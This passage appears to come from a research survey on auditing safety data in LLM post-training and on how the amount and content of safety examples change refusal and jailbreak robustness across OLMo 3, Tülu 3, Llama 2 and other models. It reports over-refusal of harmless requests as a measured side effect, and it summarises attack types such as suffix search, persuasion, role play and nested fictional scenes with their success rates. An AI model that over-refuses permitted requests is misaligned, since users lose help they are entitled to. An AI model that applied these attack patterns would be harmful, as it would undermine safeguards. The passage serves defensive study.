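Safety context distillation leaves the least trace of any source. Touvron and colleagues put an instruction to be safe and responsible (a preprompt) before an adversarial prompt and had the model answer. They then removed the preprompt and fine-tuned the model on the adversarial prompt and the safer answer, so that it would answer that way without the instruction. Some preprompts also included a template for answering prompts in a particular risk category. Because the method made some good answers vague, they kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

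The resulting rows look like ordinary demonstrations, with no trace of the preprompt. To count them, an auditor needs the code that generated the responses or a field recording each response's source. Without either, a batch of harmful prompts whose answers follow one template is a reasonable clue that a preprompt was used.

### Counting the safety rows in OLMo 3

Safety data can be counted much more exactly for OLMo 3 than for Llama 2. The OLMo 3 Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. The table gives the row counts that Ettinger and colleagues report for the three labelled safety sets. The totals and shares are my calculations.

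| Dataset | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Think 7B SFT | Think 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,957 | 2,203 | 10,227 | 927 |
| WildGuardMix | 49,373 | 12,037 | 38,315 | 5,338 |
| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | 12,431 | 41,100 | 5,616 |
| All safety rows | 110,295 | 26,671 | 89,642 | 11,881 |
| All rows | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 2,268,468 | 200,000 |
| Safety share | 5.1% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

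From SFT to DPO, the safety share of the Instruct model's data doubles, while the number of safety rows falls by three quarters, to 26,671 pairs. OLMo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints therefore differ in safety data as well as in method, as checkpoints A and B did. Both figures are needed to describe the difference, because a reader who saw only the share might think DPO was the main safety stage, while the drop in count alone might make the DPO safety data seem negligible.

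A checkpoint's total also includes the safety data used to train the checkpoint it started from. Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint because this improved its benchmark scores. After DPO, the 7B Instruct model has therefore trained on 226,608 safety rows: 89,642 in Think SFT, 110,295 in Instruct SFT and 26,671 in DPO. Many of these must be repeats, since all three stages draw on the same sources and the DPO prompts come largely from the SFT mixture. A repeated prompt still counts as safety training, but it adds less variety than a new one.

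The reinforcement-learning stage may include safety data, although its only prompt categories are mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. Of the Instruct model's 171,950 prompts, 18,955 come from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which is 11.8% safety data. A proportional sample would contain about 2,200 safety prompts. The team rewrote and filtered the prompts, so the real number could be far lower, but the lack of a safety category is a poor reason to record it as zero.

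Counts of safety examples can conflict even when the mixture is public. Tice and colleagues used the same Instruct SFT mixture and counted 150,000 safety examples from the same three datasets, about 40,000 more than Ettinger and colleagues list.

Tülu 3's DPO stage is even less clear. Lambert and colleagues list 63,695 safety prompts in a pool of 425,145, about 15%, but neither the 8B nor the 70B model used the whole pool. They break down the final mixes by source but don't give a separate figure for safety. If the 116,355 pairs built on reused SFT prompts had the same make-up as the SFT mixture, about 13,700 of them would be safety pairs, or 5% of the 8B model's mix. Two of the pool's safety sets and a mathematics set also have identical listed sizes of 26,356 prompts, which could be due to a sampling cap or a copying error. Counting the rows in the released files is safer than relying on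 published totals.

### Searching an unlabelled mixture

The quickest search looks for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies followed by "I can't". It misses polite redirections, refusals in other languages and harmful requests that got an answer. It also picks up refusals unrelated to safety. For example, part of OLMo 3's tool-use data trains the model to decline when it lacks the information or tools for a task. Some responses refuse and then comply. Meta's red-teamers found that some intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it.

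A safety classifier can check prompts regardless of the response, but it can have a high error rate. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested several classifiers on WildGuardMix using AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. LlamaGuard3-1B scored 0.65 on the part labelled by people and 0.70 on the part labelled by GPT-4. The test may understate the classifier's accuracy because it counts every adversarial prompt as harmful, even when the disguised request is harmless. Still, a classifier with scores this low would be a poor basis for an audit.

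Even a much better classifier overcounts when safety rows are rare. Suppose 5% of a two-million-row mixture is safety data, and a classifier catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 5% of everything else. It flags 90,000 safety rows and 95,000 others, so the flagged share is 9.25%, almost twice the true figure. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this:

$$p = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

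Here $p$ is the true share of safety rows, $f$ is the flagged share, $s$ is the proportion of safety rows that the classifier catches, and $a$ is the proportion of other rows that it wrongly flags. In the example, $p = (0.0925 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.05$. The values of $s$ and $a$ should come from hand-labelled rows of the same mixture, because a classifier that does well on one dataset may do badly on another.

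The third method is to search for overlap with known safety datasets. Lambert and colleagues compared prompts by runs of eight consecutive tokens and counted a match when these runs covered more than half of a test prompt. They also tried embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, but had trouble telling paraphrases from prompts on similar topics. Matching runs of tokens is precise and catches copies with small changes. It misses thorough paraphrases, translations, prompts shorter than eight tokens and any safety dataset the auditor didn't include.

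Since the methods fail in different ways, it makes sense to run all three and then read a random sample of the rows that none of them flagged. Even if 1,000 random rows contain no safety data, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. In a mixture the size of OLMo 3's Instruct SFT set, that would be about 6,500 rows, more than three times the number of safety demonstrations in Saferpaca.

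### When the developer publishes no data

Developers usually don't release a checkpoint's post-training data, so it can't be searched for safety data. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had public post-training data.

The accurate entry for such a model's safety data is "unknown". A developer's statement that it did no safety training reduces the uncertainty only slightly, because it may refer only to deliberate safety sets and not to refusals included in copied chats. If the model refuses plain harmful requests, it probably learned to do so from some data, but its behaviour doesn't show at which stage. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a stage is more informative. If refusals jump between them, that stage taught refusal, but the comparison doesn't show whether its data or its objective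 was responsible.

Outsiders can still rank finished models by robustness, and a weak preference-trained model such as Zephyr is evidence against the general claim that preference training makes models robust. A robust model is much weaker evidence for that claim, because hidden safety data could account for the result. If the developer has released the weights, researchers can train two copies of the same checkpoint on their own data. Both copies share the same unknown training history, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them, although it may affect how each responds to the new training.

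## How much a small amount of safety data changes the result

An audit may find that two checkpoints differ by only a few hundred or a few thousand safety examples in a mixture of a million rows. Even so small a difference matters for plain harmful requests. When researchers fix the training method and vary only the safety data, a few hundred examples can turn a model that answers nearly everything into one that refuses most obviously harmful requests. Safety data also have a large effect on responses to jailbreaks, and in one recent experiment they halved the rate of non-refusals. For jailbreaks, however, the number of examples is a poor predictor of the effect, and their content matters more.

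### A few hundred refusals

In an early experiment of this kind, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions and answers. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to this data. Each example paired a harmful instruction with a safe reply from GPT-3.5-Turbo, usually a refusal. They used SFT with the same settings throughout, so the differences between versions of each model come from the added safety examples.

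In a manual check of 50 malicious instructions, LLaMA 7B trained without any safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial drop. The headline figure of 3% refers to about 600 safety examples added to 20,000 instructions. The models lost almost no general ability, and LLaMA 7B's scores on three standard reading and reasoning tests stayed within one point of the original.

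Larger amounts of safety data made the model refuse too much. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this sort for the model to learn to tell them from harmful ones. The Tülu 3 team later found that adding such prompts helped prevent over-refusal. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the useful amount was somewhere between a few hundred and 2,000 examples, and a test with only harmful requests would not have revealed the upper limit.

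The protection also depended on how the safety data was worded. Bianchi and colleagues wrote one version as questions and another as commands making the same requests. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on the commands. Most jailbreaks change a request much more than turning a question into a command does, so this result is a reason to doubt that a few hundred plain refusals will protect a model against disguised requests. The team tested only direct requests and expected that skilled attackers would find ways past its models. Automatic attacks did get past Saferpaca, which Meade and colleagues trained on a mix of this kind with 2,000 safety examples.

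In the matched control by Meade and colleagues, SFT and DPO on HH-RLHF gave equally weak models. Bianchi and colleagues had considered HH-RLHF for their own experiment but rejected it because its replies to malicious questions are often generic and lack a reasonable refusal. If that is true of many preferred responses, both methods had few good refusals to learn from. Both models may therefore have failed because the safety data were weak, in which case the control is weaker evidence about whether the two methods are equally good at using strong safety data.

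### When tens of thousands are too few

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about small amounts of safety data. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 260,000 general examples mixed with varying amounts of safety data. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmless. After ordinary DPO with 60,000 safety examples, almost a fifth of the mixture, the Llama model gave harmless responses to only 77.5% of a set of naturally occurring harmful prompts.

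The team attributes this to a difference between two kinds of harmful prompts. Some have an obvious bad intent, such as insults or attempts to talk someone into something harmful. The share of harmless responses to these prompts rose quickly as the team added safety data, then levelled off. Other prompts contain dangerous content without an obvious bad intent, and a model can handle them only if it recognises the content. For example, the paper compares acetaminophen, the common painkiller, with the similar-looking name acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model that can't identify acetomorphine can't learn when to refuse requests about it from a thousand refusals about burglary. On prompts of this kind, the share of harmless responses was still rising at the largest amounts of safety data.

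Tan and colleagues then chose 14,000 safety examples by type: 10,000 with dangerous content, 3,000 with bad intent and 1,000 with both. They report 90.2% harmless responses on the same Llama model and present this as better alignment from less data. But they trained on the 14,000 examples with their own modified version of DPO, which uses a reward signal to pick out the parts of each response that matter and masks the rest, while they had used plain DPO on the 60,000. Because both the data and the algorithm changed, the gain of almost 13 points could come from either.

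The two papers disagree less than their numbers suggest. Bianchi and colleagues tested short, blunt requests, mostly between 8 and 20 words long. Tan and colleagues included 10,000 difficult cases from a search app, where a model may need background knowledge to recognise the harm. Tan and colleagues also counted the share of responses that were harmless, while Bianchi and colleagues mostly reported average harmfulness scores, which can fall a long way while some harmful answers remain. Dilution by general data probably doesn't explain the difference, because safety data made up a far larger share of the mixture in the experiment where it had less effect. A few hundred examples seem to be enough to teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, but they don't teach it to recognise every harmful request.

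As in the other paper, Tan and colleagues observed that more safety data lowered general ability and made models more likely to refuse harmless questions.

### Large mixtures: Llama 2 and Tülu 3

Meta ran a similar experiment at a larger scale while developing Llama 2. It kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples fixed and trained six variants with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. Safety samples made up about one in 900 rows in the 1% variant, or roughly 1,000 samples, and one in ten in the 100% variant. As the share rose, safety scores on risky and adversarial prompts improved markedly and the worst responses became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals became more common.

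It is unclear which training method Meta used here. The paper places the experiment in the RLHF stage but refers back to the SFT section for the training procedure. The sample counts don't settle the question, since 0.1 million is far more than the 27,540 demonstrations in Llama 2-Chat's SFT data. The most natural reading is that Meta fine-tuned the model to imitate responses taken from its preference data. All six variants used the same method, so comparing them is still informative about the amount of data, but it isn't reliable evidence about RLHF.

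Meta also compared two intermediate RLHF checkpoints, only one of which had been trained on adversarial prompts during RLHF. That checkpoint had higher safety scores, with fewer very low ones, and much the same distribution of helpfulness scores. This is the closest the Llama 2 work comes to testing the effect of safety data with RLHF held fixed. However, Meta scored both checkpoints with its safety reward model, which had also supplied the reward for unsafe prompts during RLHF. The checkpoint trained on adversarial prompts had been optimized for that score on such prompts, so it would probably have scored well even if people had found its answers no safer.

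Human red-teaming gives some independent support. Meta counted how many prompts per hour a red-teamer could write that drew a violating response from the 7-billion-parameter model. Over several rounds of red-teaming and retraining, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The safety data grew between rounds because Meta trained on examples from each one, but other parts of the model changed too, so the fall can't be attributed to the data alone.

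The Tülu 3 ablation, which retrained the model without one group of datasets, is a cleaner test. Removing the three safety sets, which made up 11.8% of the SFT prompts, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety average from 93.1 to 74.7. Nearly all other scores stayed about the same. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62.1 to 62.0, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 76.2 to 76.9. The team concluded that safety data are "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the mixture, which means that an experiment can add or remove them with little effect on other skills.

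The Tülu 3 paper also compares its SFT model with three other SFT-only models of the same size, built on Llama 3 or 3.1. Those three had safety averages of 43.5, 47.8 and 70.7, against 93.1 for Tülu 3 SFT, a spread of almost 50 points among models trained with the same method. The training mixtures differ in many ways besides safety data, so the spread is only suggestive evidence of how much safety data matters. Still, a reader who knew only that a model had SFT and no preference training could predict very little about its safety.

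The ablation is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it looks, because the safety average combines six tests, which mix plain harmful requests, jailbroken ones and harmless ones. The 18.4-point drop could come from any of these. Removing WildChat's real conversations raised the average to 95.2, so some of the ordinary chat data probably slightly offset the effect of the safety datasets.

### Five hundred examples that change how the model answers

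*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for how well a small amount of safety data protects against jailbreaks. Its dataset, ReSA, has 80,426 examples and trains a model to write a short summary of the answer it would give, check that summary against a safety policy, and only then write the reply that the user sees. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request more easily than the purpose of the answer, so the model can notice when its summary describes how to do something dangerous, even if the request looked innocent.

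The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples and reported that 500 examples gave robustness comparable to the full dataset. About 44% of the full dataset is harmful requests, so a random subset of 500 would include about 220, of which about 140 would be disguised. The rest would be harmless, though many would imitate the style of a jailbreak.

The table shows attack success rates for the same model after training on the full dataset, under the three attacks that the team also used for the subsets. These rates are converted from the published defence rates, with Llama Guard as the judge. For comparison, the table includes a version of the model the team trained on WildJailbreak, which has about 262,000 examples and conventional replies.

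| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After WildJailbreak | After full ReSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that another model refined against GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% | 66.1% | 15.7% |
| Persuasion and role play | 61.3% | 31.3% | 5.1% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 62.9% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

The WildJailbreak version had more than three times as many examples but did worse on every attack. Since WildJailbreak is also the main source of ReSA's requests, the difference in the replies probably explains much of the gap. Cao and colleagues tested this by training on only the 63,000 ReSA examples whose requests came from WildJailbreak, and these still protected better against several attacks than the 262,000 conventional examples. Both versions used SFT, but the model learned to imitate different text, which also changed how much it reasons before replying.

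The 500 examples don't show that a small number of refusals makes a model robust, because they taught a procedure that the model can apply to any request. A procedure may need fewer examples than a long list of things to refuse. The model also gave harmful answers to only about 3% of plain requests before the extra training, according to the HarmBench classifier. Qwen's developers had evidently already taught it to refuse, using an unknown amount of safety data. The 500 examples therefore extended existing refusal behavior to disguised requests, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had to teach refusal from scratch.

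Five hundred examples can also be a larger dose than the number implies. If a mixture of $N$ rows contains $n$ safety examples and training makes $E$ passes over it, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{exposures} = n \times E$$

Bianchi and colleagues used a training mixture in which 500 safety examples made up 2.4% of the data, giving at most 2,000 exposures to safety examples over four passes. Cao and colleagues trained on the same 500 examples alone for 15 passes, giving 7,500 exposures. Two passes over a million-row mixture containing those 500 examples would give 1,000 exposures, with safety examples making up only about 0.05% of the data.

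The tests of the subsets were also fairly weak. Cao and colleagues used plain requests and the three attacks in the table, none of which adapts to the target model. Two of the three resemble attacks they had used to write training examples. When an attacking model could refine its requests against the ReSA model itself, the success rate against the version trained on the full dataset rose from 15.7% to 28.1%. They did not run that attack on the 500-example version, so its robustness to adaptive attacks is unknown.

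### Removing a fifth of Tülu 3

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary training examples that weaken safety and removed them, whereas the experiments so far added or removed safety data. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model easier to jailbreak, and that a small part of the data causes most of this effect. These examples look harmless, so filters for harmful content tend to miss them.

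Reddy and colleagues therefore compared the changes that examples make to a model's weights. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $x$, and $g(u)$ the gradient on an unsafe response $u$. A small training step on $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta\, g(x)$. To a first approximation, the loss on the unsafe response then changes like this:

$$\mathcal{L}_u\big(\theta - \eta\, g(x)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}_u(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g(x),\, g(u)\rangle$$

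When the product $\langle g(x), g(u)\rangle$ is positive, training on $x$ lowers the loss on the unsafe response $u$, making the model more likely to write it, even if $x$ is an arithmetic problem. The team computed compressed gradients from the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, for all 939,343 rows of Tülu 3's SFT data. It compared them with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses from another public dataset and removed the closest-matching 20% of rows, about 188,000. The remaining rows make up the SafeTulu dataset.

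The team then fine-tuned each of four models on the full data, on SafeTulu, and on three other versions with a fifth of the rows missing. For one version it removed rows at random, for another it removed the rows a language model judged least safe, and for the third it used an earlier gradient-based method to choose the rows. The table gives the average success rate of GCG, the automatic suffix search, over three training runs.

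| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | Least safe 20% removed, by a judge | 20% removed by the earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Suffix attacks succeeded less often on SafeTulu models in all four cases. The version with rows removed at random has the same number of rows, so the smaller amount of training data can't explain the gain on the three small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, random removal lowered the success rate by 2 points, so only 2.7 points of the 4.7-point drop come from the choice of rows. Success also fell on a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful goal over several turns of conversation, but only by 3 to 7 points.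 Over-refusal changed little, and fell slightly on three of the four models, so the SafeTulu models did not become more robust by refusing everything.

The SafeTulu result is evidence against measuring safety training by counting labelled rows. The filter removed 39.4% of the WildJailbreak rows and 41.0% of the WildGuardMix rows, about twice its average rate. SafeTulu had roughly 40,000 fewer rows from these two safety sets than the full data, but still produced more robust models. Some of the removed rows may have reduced robustness. They may also have been redundant, since about 60,000 remained.

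Removing some of the training data lowered the attack success rate, but removing too much reversed the gain. On Llama 3.2 1B, GCG's success rate fell from 38.0% with the full data to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3% as Reddy and colleagues removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the rows, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. Filtering with the language-model judge worked less well. The lowest rate was 35.0%, with 10% removed, and at 40% the rate was 43.0%, higher than with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues suggest that by then the judge was removing rows that support safety. That is plausible, because at a 20% budget it had already removed 44.3% of WildGuardMix, and examples meant to teach refusal often contain the harmful subjects the judge screens for.

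It is less clear what the removed rows have in common. They included more failed attempts to run code, simple requests for a Python function and arithmetic word problems. Short, direct tasks like these may strengthen a general habit of complying immediately. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive, and they did not train models with just one of these groups removed.

Data can have a large effect, but the base model mattered more here than the filter did. With the same full dataset, GCG succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B more than three times as often as against Llama 3.1 8B, a difference of 26 points. SafeTulu's largest gain was under 11 points.

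### Replacing the safety data row for row

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of safety data fixed and changed its source. Their one-billion-parameter models come from a public collection of base models with varied pretraining data and went through Tülu 3's SFT followed by DPO. Tülu 3's safety data made up 110,800 of the 866,138 rows in the SFT mixture, or 12.8%. The team replaced those rows with 110,800 from five other public safety datasets and left the rest of the mixture and the DPO stage unchanged. They also matched the number of harmful requests paired with a refusal, at 52,123 in each version.

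The team then gave the models 3,212 jailbroken requests, collected 20 responses to each, and measured how often the models failed to refuse. With the new safety data, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% on the main set of base models, and from 52% to 36% and 52% to 38% on two other sets with different pretraining data. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that this data would make the models more vulnerable. The drops are many times larger than the two or three points by which the models typically vary with the random seed, although the rates include some refusals that the judge misclassified as compliance.

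Neither the method nor the number of refusals can explain a difference of this size, so it must come from the content of the rows. Among the known differences, Tülu 3's safety data included 225 harmful responses and refusals of 10,087 harmless requests, while the replacement had neither. The 225 harmful responses look too few to matter much, and training on refusals of harmless requests should make a model refuse more, which is the wrong direction to explain the result.

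A better candidate may be WildJailbreak's harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which come with helpful answers to limit over-refusal. A small model might learn from them to answer requests in that style. Testing this guess would require a version of Tülu 3 trained without those rows. Anyone recommending the replacement data would also need to report the over-refusal rate alongside the drop.

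The new data also changed which jailbreaks worked. The team measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.56 between two models from the same pretraining run, one trained with the old safety data and one with the new. It was about 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs with the same safety data. So changing an eighth of the SFT rows altered the pattern of weaknesses more than repeating pretraining with a different seed.

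Almost all of this disagreement was on prompts from WildJailbreak's test set, where the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.82 on a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues connect the difference to the removal of WildJailbreak's training rows. Tülu 3's safety data included requests very similar to those in the WildJailbreak half of the test, while the replacement data did not. A robustness score can therefore depend heavily on whether the safety data and the test come from the same source, even after a team has removed directly overlapping prompts, as this one did.

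None of these experiments changed the training objective, so they can't establish whether data or method has the larger effect on jailbreak robustness. They do show that a difference in data can produce gaps as large as those people attribute to methods. In the swap, the two groups of models had the same training, the same number of safety rows and the same number of refusals of harmful requests. An auditor who compared those numbers would have called their safety data matched. If one group had also used a different training method, the auditor would have credited the method with a 24-point difference that came from the choice of dataset.

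## What further training does when its data hold few or no safety examples

A later stage of training can weaken refusals even if its data have nothing to do with safety. Every stage updates the same weights, so training a model to write better recipes and Python code can also change how it responds to harmful requests. Preference training with DPO on general helpfulness data cut one small model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32 percentage points, but DPO on another preference dataset made a different model slightly harder to jailbreak.

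### Refusal erosion after DPO

Refusal erosion is the fall in a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from before a training stage to after it. Lu and colleagues, whose formula for the refusal rate $R_B$ appeared earlier, define it for a model $c$ and a set of harmful requests $B$ as

$$E_B(c) = R_B\big(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}\big) - R_B\big(\theta_c^{\text{post}}\big)$$

where $\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}$ is the checkpoint after SFT and $\theta_c^{\text{post}}$ is the checkpoint after the next stage. A negative value means that the model refuses more than before. The final refusal rate alone is harder to interpret, because a model can end with a high rate either by starting high or by losing little.

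Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, taken 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They trained six branches from it, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. Two sources were web text filtered in different ways, and the other four were mathematical text, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and the proper behaviour of AI, and safety text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft replies with critiques or revisions. Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with responses scored by AI.

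The table gives averages over three sets of plain harmful requests and three training runs. It also includes a version that received SFT without first training on the extra 500 million tokens.

| Last 500 million tokens of pretraining | Refusal rate after SFT | Points lost in DPO on UltraFeedback | Points lost in DPO on Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.6% | 37.8 | not tested |
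| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 9.1 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 6.8 |

DPO on UltraFeedback cut the web-text branch's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 90% to about 57%. When the same checkpoint was trained on Chatbot Arena votes instead, the rate fell by less than a third as much. DPO's effect on refusal therefore depends on the preference data, even when the checkpoint and training settings are the same. A team that tried only one of these datasets might conclude that DPO is bad for safety or that the damage is modest, depending on which one it used.

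The two datasets differ in size as well as source. The Arena set had about 20,000 usable pairs and took roughly 160 training steps, while UltraFeedback took 469. On average, the web-text branch lost 6.9 points per hundred steps on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Arena votes. Refusal probably doesn't fall at a steady rate, but these figures are close enough to suggest that the amount of training explains more of the gap than the source of the pairs. Training on equal numbers of pairs from each source would show whether this is right.

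When a model stops refusing a request, its answer is not always harmful. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared near its start. A trained classifier agreed with this method on 97% to 99% of replies, so the drop in refusals is real. But when they used a classifier to check the replies for harm, they found at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text branches. The safety-text branch also kept more of its refusals of harmless or borderline requests. So some of the refusals that DPO removed from the web-text branch were over-refusals, which a developer would be glad to lose. The experiment used no jailbreaks, so it shows how refusal of plain requests changed but not how much easier the models became to attack.

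### Checkpoints that score alike after SFT

After SFT, the web-text and safety-text branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. Yet the web-text branch lost 8.2 points more than the safety-text branch in the same DPO stage. The difference was only 2.3 points on Arena votes, but in both cases the safety-text branch lost about a quarter less.

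Both the content and the position of the added text mattered. The second set of web text and the mathematical text gave no protection. The writing about norms gave none overall, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so an auditor who searched the pretraining data for refusal phrases would have picked the wrong branch. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both safety text and web text. The branch that received the safety text last lost about 21 points during DPO, compared with about 36 for the branch that received it first.

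This is a reason to start both arms of a comparison from the same checkpoint. Suppose a team takes two SFT checkpoints with equal safety scores, gives DPO to one and more SFT to the other, and finds that the first now refuses fewer harmful requests than the second. The cause may be the starting checkpoint rather than DPO, since the first may have been more likely to lose refusals in any further training.

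The safety text had a much smaller effect in models with more pretraining. The same 500 million tokens reduced erosion by 9.1 points when added after 49 billion tokens (on test sets that had not been cleared of overlap with the safety text), by 3.0 points after 504 billion, and by about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because it varied by 4.5 points between seeds. Refusal also held up better in the model with 4 trillion tokens, whose web-text branch still refused about 85% of harmful requests on average after DPO. The 32-point loss in a small, lightly pretrained model is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a large one.

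### OLMo 3 from stage to stage

OLMo 3 is a more realistic case, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of a full training recipe. Safety examples made up about 6% of the preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and 10% for Instruct.

The developers' own safety scores rose at each stage. Ettinger and colleagues report scores of 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning for the 7B Think model, and 64.8, 65.3 and 68.8 for the 32B Think model. They later extended the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same dataset, and its score rose to 83.6. More training on data without a labelled safety category coincided with the largest gain in the series, the opposite of what happened to the OLMo 2 branches.

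Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) got a different result for DPO in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested the 7B checkpoints on harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and collected one response per request. A language model judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe.

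| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT improved safety by far the most. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both the Instruct and Think models. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither finished model was as safe as the Instruct SFT checkpoint. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers twice as often as its SFT checkpoint.

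One team found that the 7B Think model's safety rose after DPO, and the other found that it fell. The two teams may have measured different things. Tülu 3's safety average counted answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. If the OLMo 3 score does the same, it could rise because the model refuses fewer harmless requests, even while it answers more harmful ones. The rise was also small, at 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.5 for the 32B.

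Latif and colleagues draw no causal conclusion about reasoning training because the Instruct and Think models differ in both data and objectives. The rise in the unsafe rate after DPO calls for the same caution. Comparing the checkpoints just before and after DPO shows that something in that stage raised the rate, but the stage introduced a new loss and new data together. The preference pairs are a plausible cause, since many were built by treating a large model's response as the better one without checking whether it should have refused.

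How a model is run can also change the result. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, and Latif and colleagues compared the two modes at four model sizes without changing the weights. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the most affected model. Some of the gap between OLMo 3 Think and Instruct may therefore come from reasoning during the test, which an audit of the training data would not detect.

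The RL-Zero models, which went directly from the OLMo 3 base model to reinforcement learning, varied far more. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on precise instructions, 20.2% on a mixture, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general prompts. The base model's rate was 39.0%, so reinforcement learning lowered the rate in every case except general prompts. The rewards differed along with the prompts, and a model can score well on this benchmark by giving useless answers instead of refusing. Even so, the rates span 45 points, which makes it hard to describe the effect of reinforcement learning on safety without specifying what the model was trained on.

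### A DPO run that lowered attack success

One set of results appears to contradict the idea that general preference data weaken safety. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) proposed a change to DPO called E-DPO and trained a plain DPO model as a baseline. They also tested the public SFT checkpoint that both models started from, so we can see what plain DPO did by itself.

E-DPO changes only how training treats harmful prompts. For these, it computes the starting model's probability in the DPO score with a reminder about ethical standards in front of the prompt:

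$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the prompt with the reminder, which is meant to keep the new model close to the starting model's more careful behaviour. For harmless prompts, $x_s = x$ and the loss is the same as in DPO.

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's requests and average rates on 100 requests from AdvBench. Each average covers plain requests and ten kinds of attack.

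| Test | SFT start | Plain DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, GCG | 59.3% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 35.5% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| HarmBench, average | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| AdvBench, average | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |

Plain DPO lowered the average attack success rate on both sets of requests. On HarmBench the average fell by only 2.5 points, about as much as results varied between random seeds in the dataset-swap experiment by Chang and colleagues. Attack success fell in six of the eleven HarmBench conditions and rose in the other five. The 11.7-point drop on AdvBench is harder to attribute to chance, and much of it came from two automatic attacks, including one whose success rate fell from 91% to 44%.

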